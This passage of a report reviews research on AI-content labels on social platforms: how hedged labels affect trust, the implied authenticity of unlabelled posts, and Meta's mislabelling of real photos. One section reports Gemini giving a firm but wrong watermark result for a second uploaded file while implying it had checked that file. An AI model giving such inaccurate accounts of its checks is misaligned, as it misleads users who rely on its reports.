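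A slightly wrong unemployment figure is still useful, but a label that calls a photograph AI-generated is completely wrong if no AI was involved. The experiments with statistics may therefore understate how much a hedge reduces trust in a label.

The effect on trust also depends a good deal on where the doubt comes from. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments with almost 39,000 participants and sorts their messages into four kinds. The last column of the table below gives an equivalent of each kind for an AI check.

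| Source of the doubt | Effects on belief, credibility or intentions | Comparable AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error, given as a range or probability | Positive or none | "70% chance that AI made this" |
| Disagreement among experts or evidence | Often negative, never positive | "Our two detectors disagree" |
| A known gap in knowledge | Mixed | "We couldn't check the original file" |
| The chance that later research will change the picture | Mixed, from few studies | "Detection tools are still improving" |

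Gustafson and Rice point out that disagreement is the only kind of uncertainty that implies evidence against the claim. Labels that list what a check found can suggest disagreement where there is none. Readers might think the three results in the earlier example, "No metadata, no watermark, flagged by detection software", contradict each other, and trust the platform less as a result.

The review's favorable result for ranges and probabilities needs some qualification. Many of the experiments were small, and later pooled results show a slight loss of trust in the figure. Gretton and Mastroianni also cite a study of an acne medicine in which giving a range for the risk of side effects made the messenger less credible than giving a single figure. A narrow range did not reduce credibility when the messenger was a local doctor, but it did when the messenger was a drug company. Viewers who suspect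 a social platform of protecting its own interests may treat it more like the drug company.

### When the statement turns out to be wrong

These experiments measured trust immediately after people read a message, before they could find out whether it was right. If a forecaster calls an event "unlikely" and means a 20% chance, it should still happen one time in five. Jenkins, Harris and Lark gave people forecasts in words, numbers or both, then told them that the unlikely event had happened. Forecasters lost the least credibility when they had used only numbers, whether a single figure or a range. Gretton and Mastroianni also report evidence that people accept bad news more easily after a numerical estimate than after a word such as "unlikely".

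Many people probably hear "unlikely" as a prediction that the event won't happen. If a platform labels a picture "Unlikely to be AI-generated" and it turns out that AI did make it, the label looks like a mistake. The label "20% chance that AI made this" would be easier to defend, because it mentions the outcome that occurred.

Expressing doubt early can also reduce the loss of trust when the evidence changes. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux and colleagues gave people a government announcement about a COVID vaccine. One version stated the vaccine's effectiveness as a single figure, and the other gave a range and explained why the figure was uncertain. Participants then learned that the vaccine worked less well than the announcement had suggested. Trust in the government's representative generally fell, but it fell less among people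 who had read the uncertain version. The trial combined several ways of expressing doubt, so it's unclear whether the range or the explanation made the difference.

The road-salting game is a counterexample, since students who saw percentages lost as much trust as the others when the forecast errors doubled. Those students saw an outcome every night, while people in the vaccine trial received one piece of bad news. Social media users see labels constantly but seldom learn whether one was right, and Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on whether repeated admissions of uncertainty reduce trust.

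The timing of an explanation may matter too. Reminding people that official COVID guidance had changed made experts seem less credible, but the damage was smaller when people were warned beforehand that change was normal and a sign of scientific progress. In a study of an invented flu outbreak in Spain, the health ministry lost trust when it admitted uncertainty, even when it added that nobody has perfect knowledge of a health risk. A platform that expects to revise its labels would probably do better to say so when it introduces them than to attach an apology to every doubtful one.

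### Trust in content with an AI label

Almost all experiments on AI labels have used labels that say without hedging that AI made something. These experiments can provide a baseline for judging how labels that express doubt affect trust.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, surveyed 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. The sample was unusually good because the survey company had recruited its panel from randomly drawn addresses instead of accepting volunteers. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated it.

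| Outcome | Effect of the AI label | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy of the article | −0.16 | 5 points |
| Interest in learning more about the policy | −0.10 | 4 points |
| Support for the policy | No reliable effect | 5 points |
| Concern about misinformation in online news | No reliable effect | 5 points |

The label made the article seem slightly less accurate without making people more worried about online news in general. That is reassuring, but concern about misinformation is only one part of general trust, and each person saw one label once. The survey also didn't cover what people thought of the organisation that attached the label.

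The label's effect on perceived accuracy was 0.16 points smaller among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. If so, the penalty may shrink as people get used to the technology. It may already be smaller than in 2024, when about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

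The American study *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* found no penalty for labeling. Its messages, written by GPT-4o, raised support for four little-known policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Support rose by almost the same amount with or without an AI label, with a difference of 0.1 points and a margin of error of about 1.8. The labels also made no reliable difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

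Among people who saw the label, 94.6% believed that AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. They believed the label but judged the argument as before. The label described the author as an expert AI model, which may have offset some of the distrust that simply mentioning ChatGPT caused in Britain. Older participants were an exception, since messages labelled as AI persuaded them less than messages labelled as written by a human expert.

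Neither study tested a hedge or a warning that the labels could be wrong. A survey experiment in Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, is designed to test such a warning. Respondents imagine a social platform that automatically labels AI content. Half are also told that the system can miss AI content and label human work by mistake. Comparing the two halves would show whether admitting these errors changes how people respond to the labels.

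The paper doesn't show whether admitting doubt reduces trust, because it uses the survey to test a tool that looks for flaws in questionnaires. The respondents were characters simulated by a language model, such as a 63-year-old tatami maker in Japan, and six people, three in each half, who were paid to criticise the questions. Six people are far too few to measure an effect on trust, and simulated answers can't stand in for human ones here. Hazra and colleagues say they don't offer simulation as a replacement for human studies. One of them is still developing the survey, so evidence from real respondents may follow.

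The tool found a gap in the design that would matter for any such experiment. The survey shows people four posts, two true and two false, but it had no question about which were which. Without one, the researchers couldn't tell whether a warning about fallible labels made people more discerning or just more doubtful about everything.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In the spring of 2024, Meta began labeling pictures on Facebook and Instagram "Made with AI" when it detected signals that AI tools leave in a file. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on his picture of a basketball game and suspected that a change in Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it. Others found that using an AI tool to remove a speck or a small object was enough to trigger the label.

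In July 2024 Meta conceded that its labels hadn't always matched people's expectations and changed the wording to "AI info", which it still uses. That September it moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited.

Meta had often detected AI use correctly, since the editing software had recorded the use of an AI tool. The mistake was the word "Made", which turned a small edit into a claim about the whole picture. Adding a probability would not have helped, because Meta could be almost certain that someone had used AI. "Very likely made with AI" would have been just as unfair to the photographers. "Edited with an AI tool" would have been firm and accurate.

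The "AI info" label is vague enough to avoid the false claim, but it doesn't express doubt either. A viewer who doesn't open it may still conclude that AI made the picture. Meta could defend the new label more easily than the old one, but whether it solves the photographers' problem depends on how viewers interpret it.

### Gemini's contradictory answers

The contradictory watermark results that Schenk reported in July 2026 had a different cause, which he found with a test. He had Gemini generate a picture and a video of a confused-looking robot, and he took a photograph and a video of a confused-looking fact-checker. He opened four chats, uploaded one item to each and asked whether it had a watermark. Then he uploaded each item's counterpart to the same chat and asked again.

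In all four chats, Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file. It reported a watermark for the real person when the robot came first, and none for the robot when the person came first. A message about connecting to a verification tool appeared after each question, so users had good reason to think Gemini had checked the new file. Colleagues reproduced the fault with other material. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm it.

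In this test, the answers were firm and, for the second file, always wrong. Including the file name in each result might have exposed the fault at once.

Schenk still called a SynthID mark a very strong indicator of AI, and he advised people to start a fresh chat for each file until Google fixed the problem. Because he had found exactly where the error arose, readers could distrust the chatbot's handling of a second upload and still trust the watermark. A vague admission that the checker was unreliable would not have let them separate the two.

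### The price of a hedge and the price of an error

A platform might compare the two with a rough calculation. The earlier detector's flags are right 68% of the time, so if the platform puts a firm label on every flagged post, 32 labels in 100 are wrong. If 1% of the people who see a wrong label ever find out, and each of them loses one point of trust in the platform on a seven-point scale, the average loss per view is 0.32 × 0.01 × 1, or about 0.003 points.

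The bare warning in the 12-country study lowered trust in the source by 0.12 points. If a similar warning on a label lowered trust as much, the platform would lose almost 40 times more trust from the warning than from the errors, even if the warning prevented all the damage from those errors. The warning would prevent more loss of trust than it caused only if more than about 37% of viewers discovered the mistakes. Giving a number might do so at a much lower rate of discovery, since ranges had no reliable effect on trust in the source. These figures come from statistics about a disease, and nobody has measured how either loss of trust builds up over hundreds of labels, so the comparison shows only which quantities matter.

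How much trust a platform loses through confident mistakes depends mainly on the share of people who find out. Probably only a tiny share of ordinary viewers do, so a platform can make such mistakes for a long time without losing much of their trust. But everyone whose own work is wrongly labelled can tell. Photographers who saw "Made with AI" on their real pictures knew immediately that the label was misleading, and their complaints made Meta change it.

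A platform that surveys its average user could conclude that firm labels are better for trust than hedged ones, even if a third of the firm labels are wrong. But the survey would miss most of the harm from wrong labels, because only a small fraction of users suffer it. To measure that harm, the platform would have to survey the people whose content it had labelled.

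## What people conclude from labelled and unlabelled content

Most posts in a feed carry no AI label, and viewers may draw conclusions from a missing label too. If a platform marks some pictures as machine-made, a viewer might think an unmarked picture has passed a check. Researchers call the resulting rise in the perceived authenticity of unlabelled content the implied authenticity effect. Viewers can also read too much into a label, taking "AI-generated" to mean that the story told with the picture is false. Graded labels affect both conclusions because they put a label on more posts and change what it means to have none.

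### The implied truth effect

The idea that labelling some content changes how people judge the rest comes from research on fact-checking. After the 2016 US election, Facebook began to put the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on some false news stories. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Implied Truth Effect* that fact-checkers may have approved a headline without the warning, or may never have looked at it. Readers who think it may have been approved should believe it a little more than they would if no headlines carried warnings.

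One model of how people judge headlines assumes a reader who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. Let t be the reader's prior belief that a headline is true, and c the chance that fact-checkers have examined it. If the checkers make no mistakes, belief in a headline not marked false rises from t to t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − c)). A reader who thinks that half of all headlines are true and that checkers examine half of them should give an unmarked one a 67% chance of being true. The full model allows for mistakes by the checkers and still predicts a rise.

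In 2017, Pennycook and colleagues tested how putting warnings on some headlines affects belief in those headlines and in the unmarked ones. They recruited 5,271 Americans online, and each person rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For one group, six of the false headlines carried Facebook's warning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered the perceived accuracy of the marked headlines by 0.032 each and raised that of the other 18, most of which were true, by 0.011 each. Because there were three times as many unmarked headlines, these changes nearly cancelled out and average belief hardly changed.

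In a second experiment, 1,568 people who shared political content online said which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing. In one group, a red "FALSE" stamp covered the picture on 12 of the 16 false headlines. Another group saw those stamps as well as a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines.

| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
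| False headline with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headline without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headline with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headline without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

A "FALSE" stamp cut sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points but raised sharing of unstamped false headlines by 6.4. On these figures, stamps reduce the total sharing of false headlines only if more than about 32% of them are stamped, which is close to the researchers' estimate of a third. They add that the increase for unstamped headlines may be smaller if people believe that checkers miss most headlines.

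Among people who saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% concluded that the unstamped headlines had passed a check. This was mostly sound reasoning, because the instructions said that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, so about 12 of the 20 unstamped ones would have been checked and found true. The inference was wrong for the four false headlines that nobody had checked, and people became more willing to share those.

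Delays in labelling make this worse. According to a leaked 2017 email cited by Pennycook and colleagues, Facebook took more than three days to add the warning after fact-checkers had disputed a story. Until then, a false story looked like any other unmarked post, on a site where readers had learned to expect warnings.

First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, a review by a group that studied online misinformation, raised the same concern about synthetic media, asking whether there would be an "implied un-manipulated effect". But unlike a fact-check, which assesses whether a story is true, an AI label describes where a picture came from. Viewers may take the lack of a label to mean that no AI was involved, that the event really happened, or both.

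### What a missing label should tell viewers

This inference is partly correct, and an example shows how much. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 posts are machine-made. The platform puts a firm label on 120 of these and, by mistake, on 7 human-made posts. It could also add "Possibly AI-generated" to posts with weaker evidence, which would cover 90 more machine-made posts and 35 human-made ones.

| Label on the post | Posts | Machine-made | Share machine-made |
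|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm labels only** | | | |
| "Made with AI" | 127 | 120 | 94% |
| No label | 873 | 180 | 21% |
| **Firm and hedged labels** | | | |
| "Made with AI" | 127 | 120 | 94% |
| "Possibly AI-generated" | 125 | 90 | 72% |
| No label | 748 | 90 | 12% |

With firm labels only, a viewer who knew these figures should lower the chance that an unlabelled post is machine-made from 30% to 21%. Adding the hedged label lowers it to 12%. The hedged label therefore makes a missing label more informative, but it also casts doubt on more human-made posts, since the number with some kind of AI label rises from 7 to 42 out of 700.

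The extra, hedged label helps people whose threshold for dismissing a picture lies between 12% and 72%. Someone at 15% can now trust unlabelled posts, and someone at 50% now has a reason to dismiss the 125 doubtful ones. The news editor in the flood example, with a threshold of 5%, should still hold back every picture from a stranger, because even 12% is too high. The driver, with a threshold of 80%, should still dismiss only pictures with a firm label.

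Viewers go wrong if they treat 21% or 12% as zero. They can also go wrong by applying a correct average to a kind of post it doesn't fit. Suppose 50 of the 300 machine-made posts come from people who strip the marks and disguise the output so well that the posts get neither label. Those 50 make up 5% of all posts, 5.7% of the unlabelled posts under firm labels and 6.7% under graded ones. As the platform adds more labels, an unlabelled post becomes more likely to be human-made but also more likely to be a disguised fake.

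How much a viewer should infer from a missing label also depends on how many machine-made posts the platform catches. If it caught 10% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of human-made posts, 28% of unlabelled posts would be machine-made, barely below the 30% of all posts that are. If it caught 90% instead, the share would be 4%. Viewers can't tell from the feed what percentage the platform catches.

Most viewers also don't know the base rate. Someone who assumed that one post in ten was machine-made would see labels on more than one in eight, and should raise that estimate. If that person learned all the figures in the example, their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled post is machine-made would rise from 10% to 21%. AI labels can therefore make unlabelled content look more authentic to one person and less authentic to another, without either making a mistake.

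### Experiments on unlabelled content

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested the effect on 877 Instagram users in Germany in April 2025. Each person saw 12 Instagram-style posts. Six showed news photographs of real events, and six showed images AI had generated or altered, such as the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three randomly chosen AI images carried the label "AI-generated" or "Misleading". People then rated whether each event had really taken place, on a scale the researchers converted to 0–1.

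Both labels lowered the ratings of the images that carried them by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. Ratings of the unlabelled images rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the size of that drop. The uncertainty range for the rise is 0.014 to 0.100 standard deviations, so it is probably real but very small.

It is also small compared with what the labels implied. A viewer who knew that six of the 12 images were AI-generated, and that three of those were labelled, should have lowered their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled image was AI-generated from 50% to 33%. Belief in the events moved by about two points in a hundred. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because participants didn't know the mix and were judging the events rather than where the images came from, but nothing here suggests that viewers read too much into a missing label.

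The rise was larger for real photographs (0.024) than for AI images (0.011), and only the rise for photographs was statistically reliable. If that difference is genuine, most of the extra belief went to real photographs, but Pawelczyk and colleagues caution that their study was too small to settle this. If we apply the calculation used for the "FALSE" stamps to the overall rise of 0.019, labels would reduce total belief in AI images if more than about 17% of those images were labelled. The best systems tested on circulating images detect well over that share. The participants were 31 on average and rated their internet skills highly, so older users might respond differently.

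*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports an effect in the same direction from two much larger survey experiments, in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. When only some of the AI images carried labels, people saw the unlabelled content as more authentic.

*It Works When It Works* tested labels on political images and found almost no overall effect, and its analysis identified two influences that nearly cancel out. Seeing labelled synthetic images made later unlabelled ones seem more authentic, but it also made people more sceptical in general. The example of the viewer who underestimated how common fakes are shows how both can happen at once, since each label is evidence that the platform catches fakes and that fakes are common.

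For headlines, the effect seems to be absent or too small to detect. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines in 2023, half of them written by ChatGPT, and divided people into five groups:

| Group | Headlines with the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" |
|---|---|
| No labels | None |
| Correct labels | All eight AI headlines |
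| Missing labels | Four of the eight AI headlines |
| Wrong labels | Four of the eight AI headlines and four of the eight human ones |
| "False" labels | None, but all false headlines carried the label "False" |

The experiment found no spillover onto unlabelled headlines, as a later paper on image labels notes, but a spillover could have been too small to detect. The AI label lowered ratings by only 2.66 percentage points. If ratings of unlabelled headlines rose by a third as much, as in the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, the gain would be 0.9 points, and each group had only about 400 people.

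In the group with wrong labels, half of the human headlines and half of the AI headlines were labelled, so the label gave no information about origin. People in that group had no reason to treat labelled and unlabelled headlines differently, but they couldn't have known that. Across the study, the label lowered ratings of both human-written and AI-written headlines, so writers also get lower ratings when a platform wrongly flags their work.

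### True claims with an AI label

Altay and Gilardi found that the "AI-generated" label lowered both perceived accuracy and willingness to share, whether the headline was true or false. The "False" label lowered ratings by 9.33 points, more than three times as much, so people did not treat the two labels as synonyms. Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions of the headlines as slightly more accurate than the human originals.

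In a second experiment, the penalty depended on how much people thought AI had done. Some participants read that AI had only improved the clarity and style, others that it had written a first draft, and others that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered ratings only for the last group and for people who got no explanation. Readers evidently assume full automation unless told otherwise. A hedge such as "Possibly AI-generated" wouldn't correct that assumption, because it expresses doubt about whether AI was involved but doesn't indicate how much it did.

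An AI label also makes people less likely to believe a true caption. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union in April 2025. Each person judged 24 social media posts, six for each combination of a human-made or AI-generated image and a true or false claim. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and in the last group a third of the labels were wrong. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

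| Image | Claim | Effect of labels on the share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | Higher |
| AI-generated | True | Lower |
| Human-made | False | Lower |
| Human-made | True | No reliable difference |

Labels slightly improved people's ability to reject false claims that came with AI images, from 82.1% judged correctly without labels to 84.9% with them. But labels also led people to doubt more true claims with AI images and believe more false claims with ordinary photographs. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their average score on a standard measure of this ability, where 0 means guessing, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference barely large enough to count as reliable.

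In the group with correct labels, a missing label meant that no AI had made the picture. Viewers who concluded that were right about the origin, but some of them then believed a false caption on an ordinary photograph. Better detection can't remove this error, so even a perfect labelling system could help people who repost real photographs with false captions.

In the group where a third of the labels were wrong, people still relied on them, so more of them believed false claims shown with unlabelled AI images. People also had little idea of how accurate the labels were. When asked afterwards, 72% of the group with some wrong labels thought that some AI images had lacked a label, but so did 67% of the group with only correct labels. Almost half of the group with only correct labels also believed that some human-made images had been wrongly labelled.

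These viewers suspected errors in the labels but still used them as a guide to truth. This matters for hedged labels because their supporters expect viewers who know that a label can be wrong to give it less weight.

It can be reasonable to doubt a claim because of its AI image, depending on the feed. In this experiment, half of the claims with AI images were true, so the label was no evidence either way. The researchers couldn't find enough real examples of true posts with AI images, so they created them by taking false posts from fact-checking sites and rewriting the captions. They suggest that participants may have seen no good reason for real news to come with an AI image, and they note that most news agencies don't yet use realistic ones. On a platform where that holds, a label on a news picture is some evidence against the story, but this evidence will weaken as more honest publishers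 use generated illustrations.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labels reduced people's belief in posts with true claims and their willingness to share them. But *It Works When It Works* found that labels told people how an image was made without changing how truthful they thought it was. The American study of policy messages described earlier also found no effect on how accurate people thought the messages were.

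### Science posts in China

In spring 2024, for *Visible sources and invisible risks* (2026), Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight short posts about food safety and disease, in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote four from accurate explanations and four from rumours. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". People rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5. The table gives the average rating for each kind of post relative to a true post with the notice, calculated from the paper's statistical model.

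| Post | Without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| True | +0.21 | 0 |
| False | −0.63 | +0.09 |

The notice made true posts slightly less credible and false posts much more credible. People rated true posts 0.84 points above false ones without the notice, a gap that disappeared when they saw it.

Lin and Zhang suggest that the label helped claims that looked factual because it made people think of machines as objective. They suggest it also took away the human expertise that makes a good explanation convincing. They link the result to favourable attitudes to AI in China. People with more negative views of AI gained less confidence in the false posts about food, but still gained some.

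The way the posts were chosen may be a simpler explanation. The researchers used a pilot test to select true posts that people found credible and false posts that people mostly disbelieved, so ratings of the true posts had more room to fall and ratings of the false ones had more room to rise. A notice that distracted people, or made them less sure of their own judgment, would push both toward the middle. The study used only four false posts, and no other experiment here found that a label made falsehoods this much more credible, so the result needs repeating before a platform acts on it. It is still a reason to be careful with labels that describe a check, because "detected" may have suggested to some readers that a system had examined the post and that they didn't need to.

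### Why the results differ

| Study | Content | Effect on unlabelled content | Effect of a label on true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Instagram-style images | Slightly more authentic | Not tested |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | Political news posts | More authentic | Less belief |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Posts with images | More belief in false claims with human-made images | Less belief |
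| *It Works When It Works* | Political images | Almost none | No effect on perceived truth |
| Altay and Gilardi | Headlines | None found | Slightly less belief |
| Lin and Zhang | Science posts | Not tested | Less belief |

The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether an event had happened, while Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked whether the caption's main claim was true. *It Works When It Works* measured beliefs about human involvement and truth separately, and labels changed only beliefs about human involvement. A viewer can conclude that a person took a picture without believing the story attached to it, so a study that measures one belief can find an effect that a study of the other does not.

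A study's instructions also matter. Höltervennhoff and colleagues described the task as identifying posts with false claims, then told participants in the labelled groups that the platform marked images that might be AI-generated. Those participants could easily have taken the labels as a hint about which posts were false. Somebody scrolling for entertainment isn't looking for falsehoods and might ignore the same label.

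The measured benefit of a label depends on the mix of posts in the study. Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading AI images, so any loss of belief was a gain in accuracy. Studies that added true claims and ordinary photographs could also detect when labels made people less accurate. All of these mixes are artificial. Half of the images in the German study were AI-generated, and seeing that many fakes may have made viewers more suspicious than they would be in their own feeds.

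Time and place probably contribute too, since the surveys ran between 2023 and 2025 in countries with different attitudes to AI. But the pattern for unlabelled content is fairly consistent after accounting for how much labels changed beliefs about the labelled posts. Unlabelled posts gained a little where that change was large and had little to gain where labels did almost nothing.

### Labelling authentic content

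A platform could make a missing label less misleading by marking content it knows to be genuine. Pennycook and colleagues tested this with their "TRUE" stamps. Their model predicts that the implied truth effect will vanish if checkers mark both true and false headlines, because an unmarked headline then hasn't been checked. With the stamps, the share of people who thought unstamped headlines had passed a check fell from 38.3% to 16.0%, and the rise in sharing disappeared.

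The "TRUE" stamp helped the stories that had it, but it also made people less willing to share headlines without a stamp. For unstamped true headlines, willingness to share was 35.2%, compared with 40.9% in the group that saw no stamps at all.

The same thing would happen with AI labels in the worked example. Suppose the platform uses firm labels only and also marks human-made posts that have a valid camera record. If it marks 273 of them, 600 posts are left without a label, and 180 of those are machine-made. That is 30%, the same as in the whole pool, so a missing label is no evidence of origin either way. If camera records become common and the platform marks 500 posts, 180 of the remaining 373 are machine-made, or 48%. A genuine video from a witness whose cheap phone makes no camera record would then be in a group where almost half of the posts are machine-made.

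Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest trying labels such as "Human-made" but didn't test any. Höltervennhoff and colleagues, who favour more ways of certifying authentic material, report that YouTube already shows the notice "Captured with a camera" when a video's signed metadata supports it. But they found that more people believed false claims with human-made images when those images merely lacked an AI label, so an explicit mark of authenticity might help such claims even more. They also cite a study of provenance notices in which people confused how far to trust the notice with how far to trust the content. If someone reposts a video with a false date, an accurate "Captured with a camera" notice can still make the date more believable.

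### "Not checked" and "origin unknown"

Another remedy is to put a notice on posts whose origin the platform couldn't establish. Whether the notice adds information depends on which posts get it. If the platform in the example checks every post and writes "Origin unknown" on all 873 that receive no firm label, each of those posts still has a 21% chance of being machine-made, the same as if it had been left blank. The notice could only correct viewers who would otherwise have assumed that a post without a label was not machine-made.

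A "not checked" notice can give viewers more information if the platform checks only some posts. In the example, an unchecked post has a 30% chance of being machine-made, and a checked post with no label has a 21% chance. Few people would act differently because of that gap. If the check caught 90% of machine-made posts, the chances would be 30% and 4%, and the notice would be useful. A platform with a weak detector therefore gains little from marking which posts it hasn't checked, and might mislead people into thinking its check is more reliable than it is.

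None of the experiments described here tested a notice such as "Origin unknown" on AI content. Lin and Zhang propose adding a warning that information "has not been independently verified" to the AI label, but they do not test it. A platform would have to choose whether to express doubt about a post's truth, as their warning does, or about its source, as "Origin unknown" does.

The nearest evidence again comes from the second headline experiment. In the group that saw both stamps, 16% thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check, even though they had read that nobody had checked them. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, the instructions explained that an unstamped headline could be either unchecked or true, but many people still assumed it was one or the other. An explanation at the start, like a platform's help page, reduces the confusion only if the labels themselves distinguish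 unchecked content from content that has passed a check.

A notice on each post might work better than an instruction that people have to remember. But in the example, "Origin unknown" would appear on 87% of posts, and viewers would probably learn to ignore it or decide that the platform knows very little. Warnings that a figure is uncertain, without further detail, have lowered trust in published figures, and the notice could do the same to ordinary photographs.

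### Unlabelled content beside hedged labels

None of these experiments measured the implied authenticity effect of hedged labels. Those that looked for a spillover used firm labels, such as "AI-generated", "Misleading" or "FALSE". Höltervennhoff and colleagues came closest by telling people that the platform marked images that might be AI-generated, but the label on the image was firm. The mock feed with "Possible AI Involvement" labels, described earlier, had no comparison group without labels.

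Hedged labels might raise belief in unlabelled posts either less or more than firm labels do. If people notice the hedge, a hedged label lowers belief in the marked post less than a firm one, so it should also raise belief in unmarked posts less. But a platform that labels even its doubtful cases gives the impression that it has no doubts about the rest. The arithmetic supports the stronger effect, since a viewer should estimate a 12% chance that an unlabelled post is machine-made under graded labels and a 21% chance under firm ones. People who take "possibly" as "yes" would have even more reason to think that the platform catches everything.

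People's opinions don't settle whether labels should be graded. Before their survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran five discussion groups with 18 people. Some worried that a detector's probability would be hard to interpret, while one group thought that showing it would make labels more informative and let users decide for themselves. In the survey, 48% considered a missing label and a wrong label equally bad, 34% thought an unlabelled AI image was worse, and 17% thought a wrongly labelled human image was worse. Grading reduces the number of unlabelled AI images, the error more people consider worse, but increases the number of wrongly labelled human images.

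An experiment could separate the possibilities by showing the same feed to four groups, with no labels, firm labels only, firm and hedged labels, or firm and hedged labels plus "Origin unknown" on the rest. The posts would need to include true and false claims, each with both AI-made and other pictures. For each post, people would estimate the chance that AI made the picture and the chance that the claim is true. Researchers could compare the first estimate with the real share of machine-made posts in each group to see whether viewers infer too much or too little from a missing label. The second estimate would show whether doubts about a picture's origin make people doubt the claim, and whether hedged labels make that less common.
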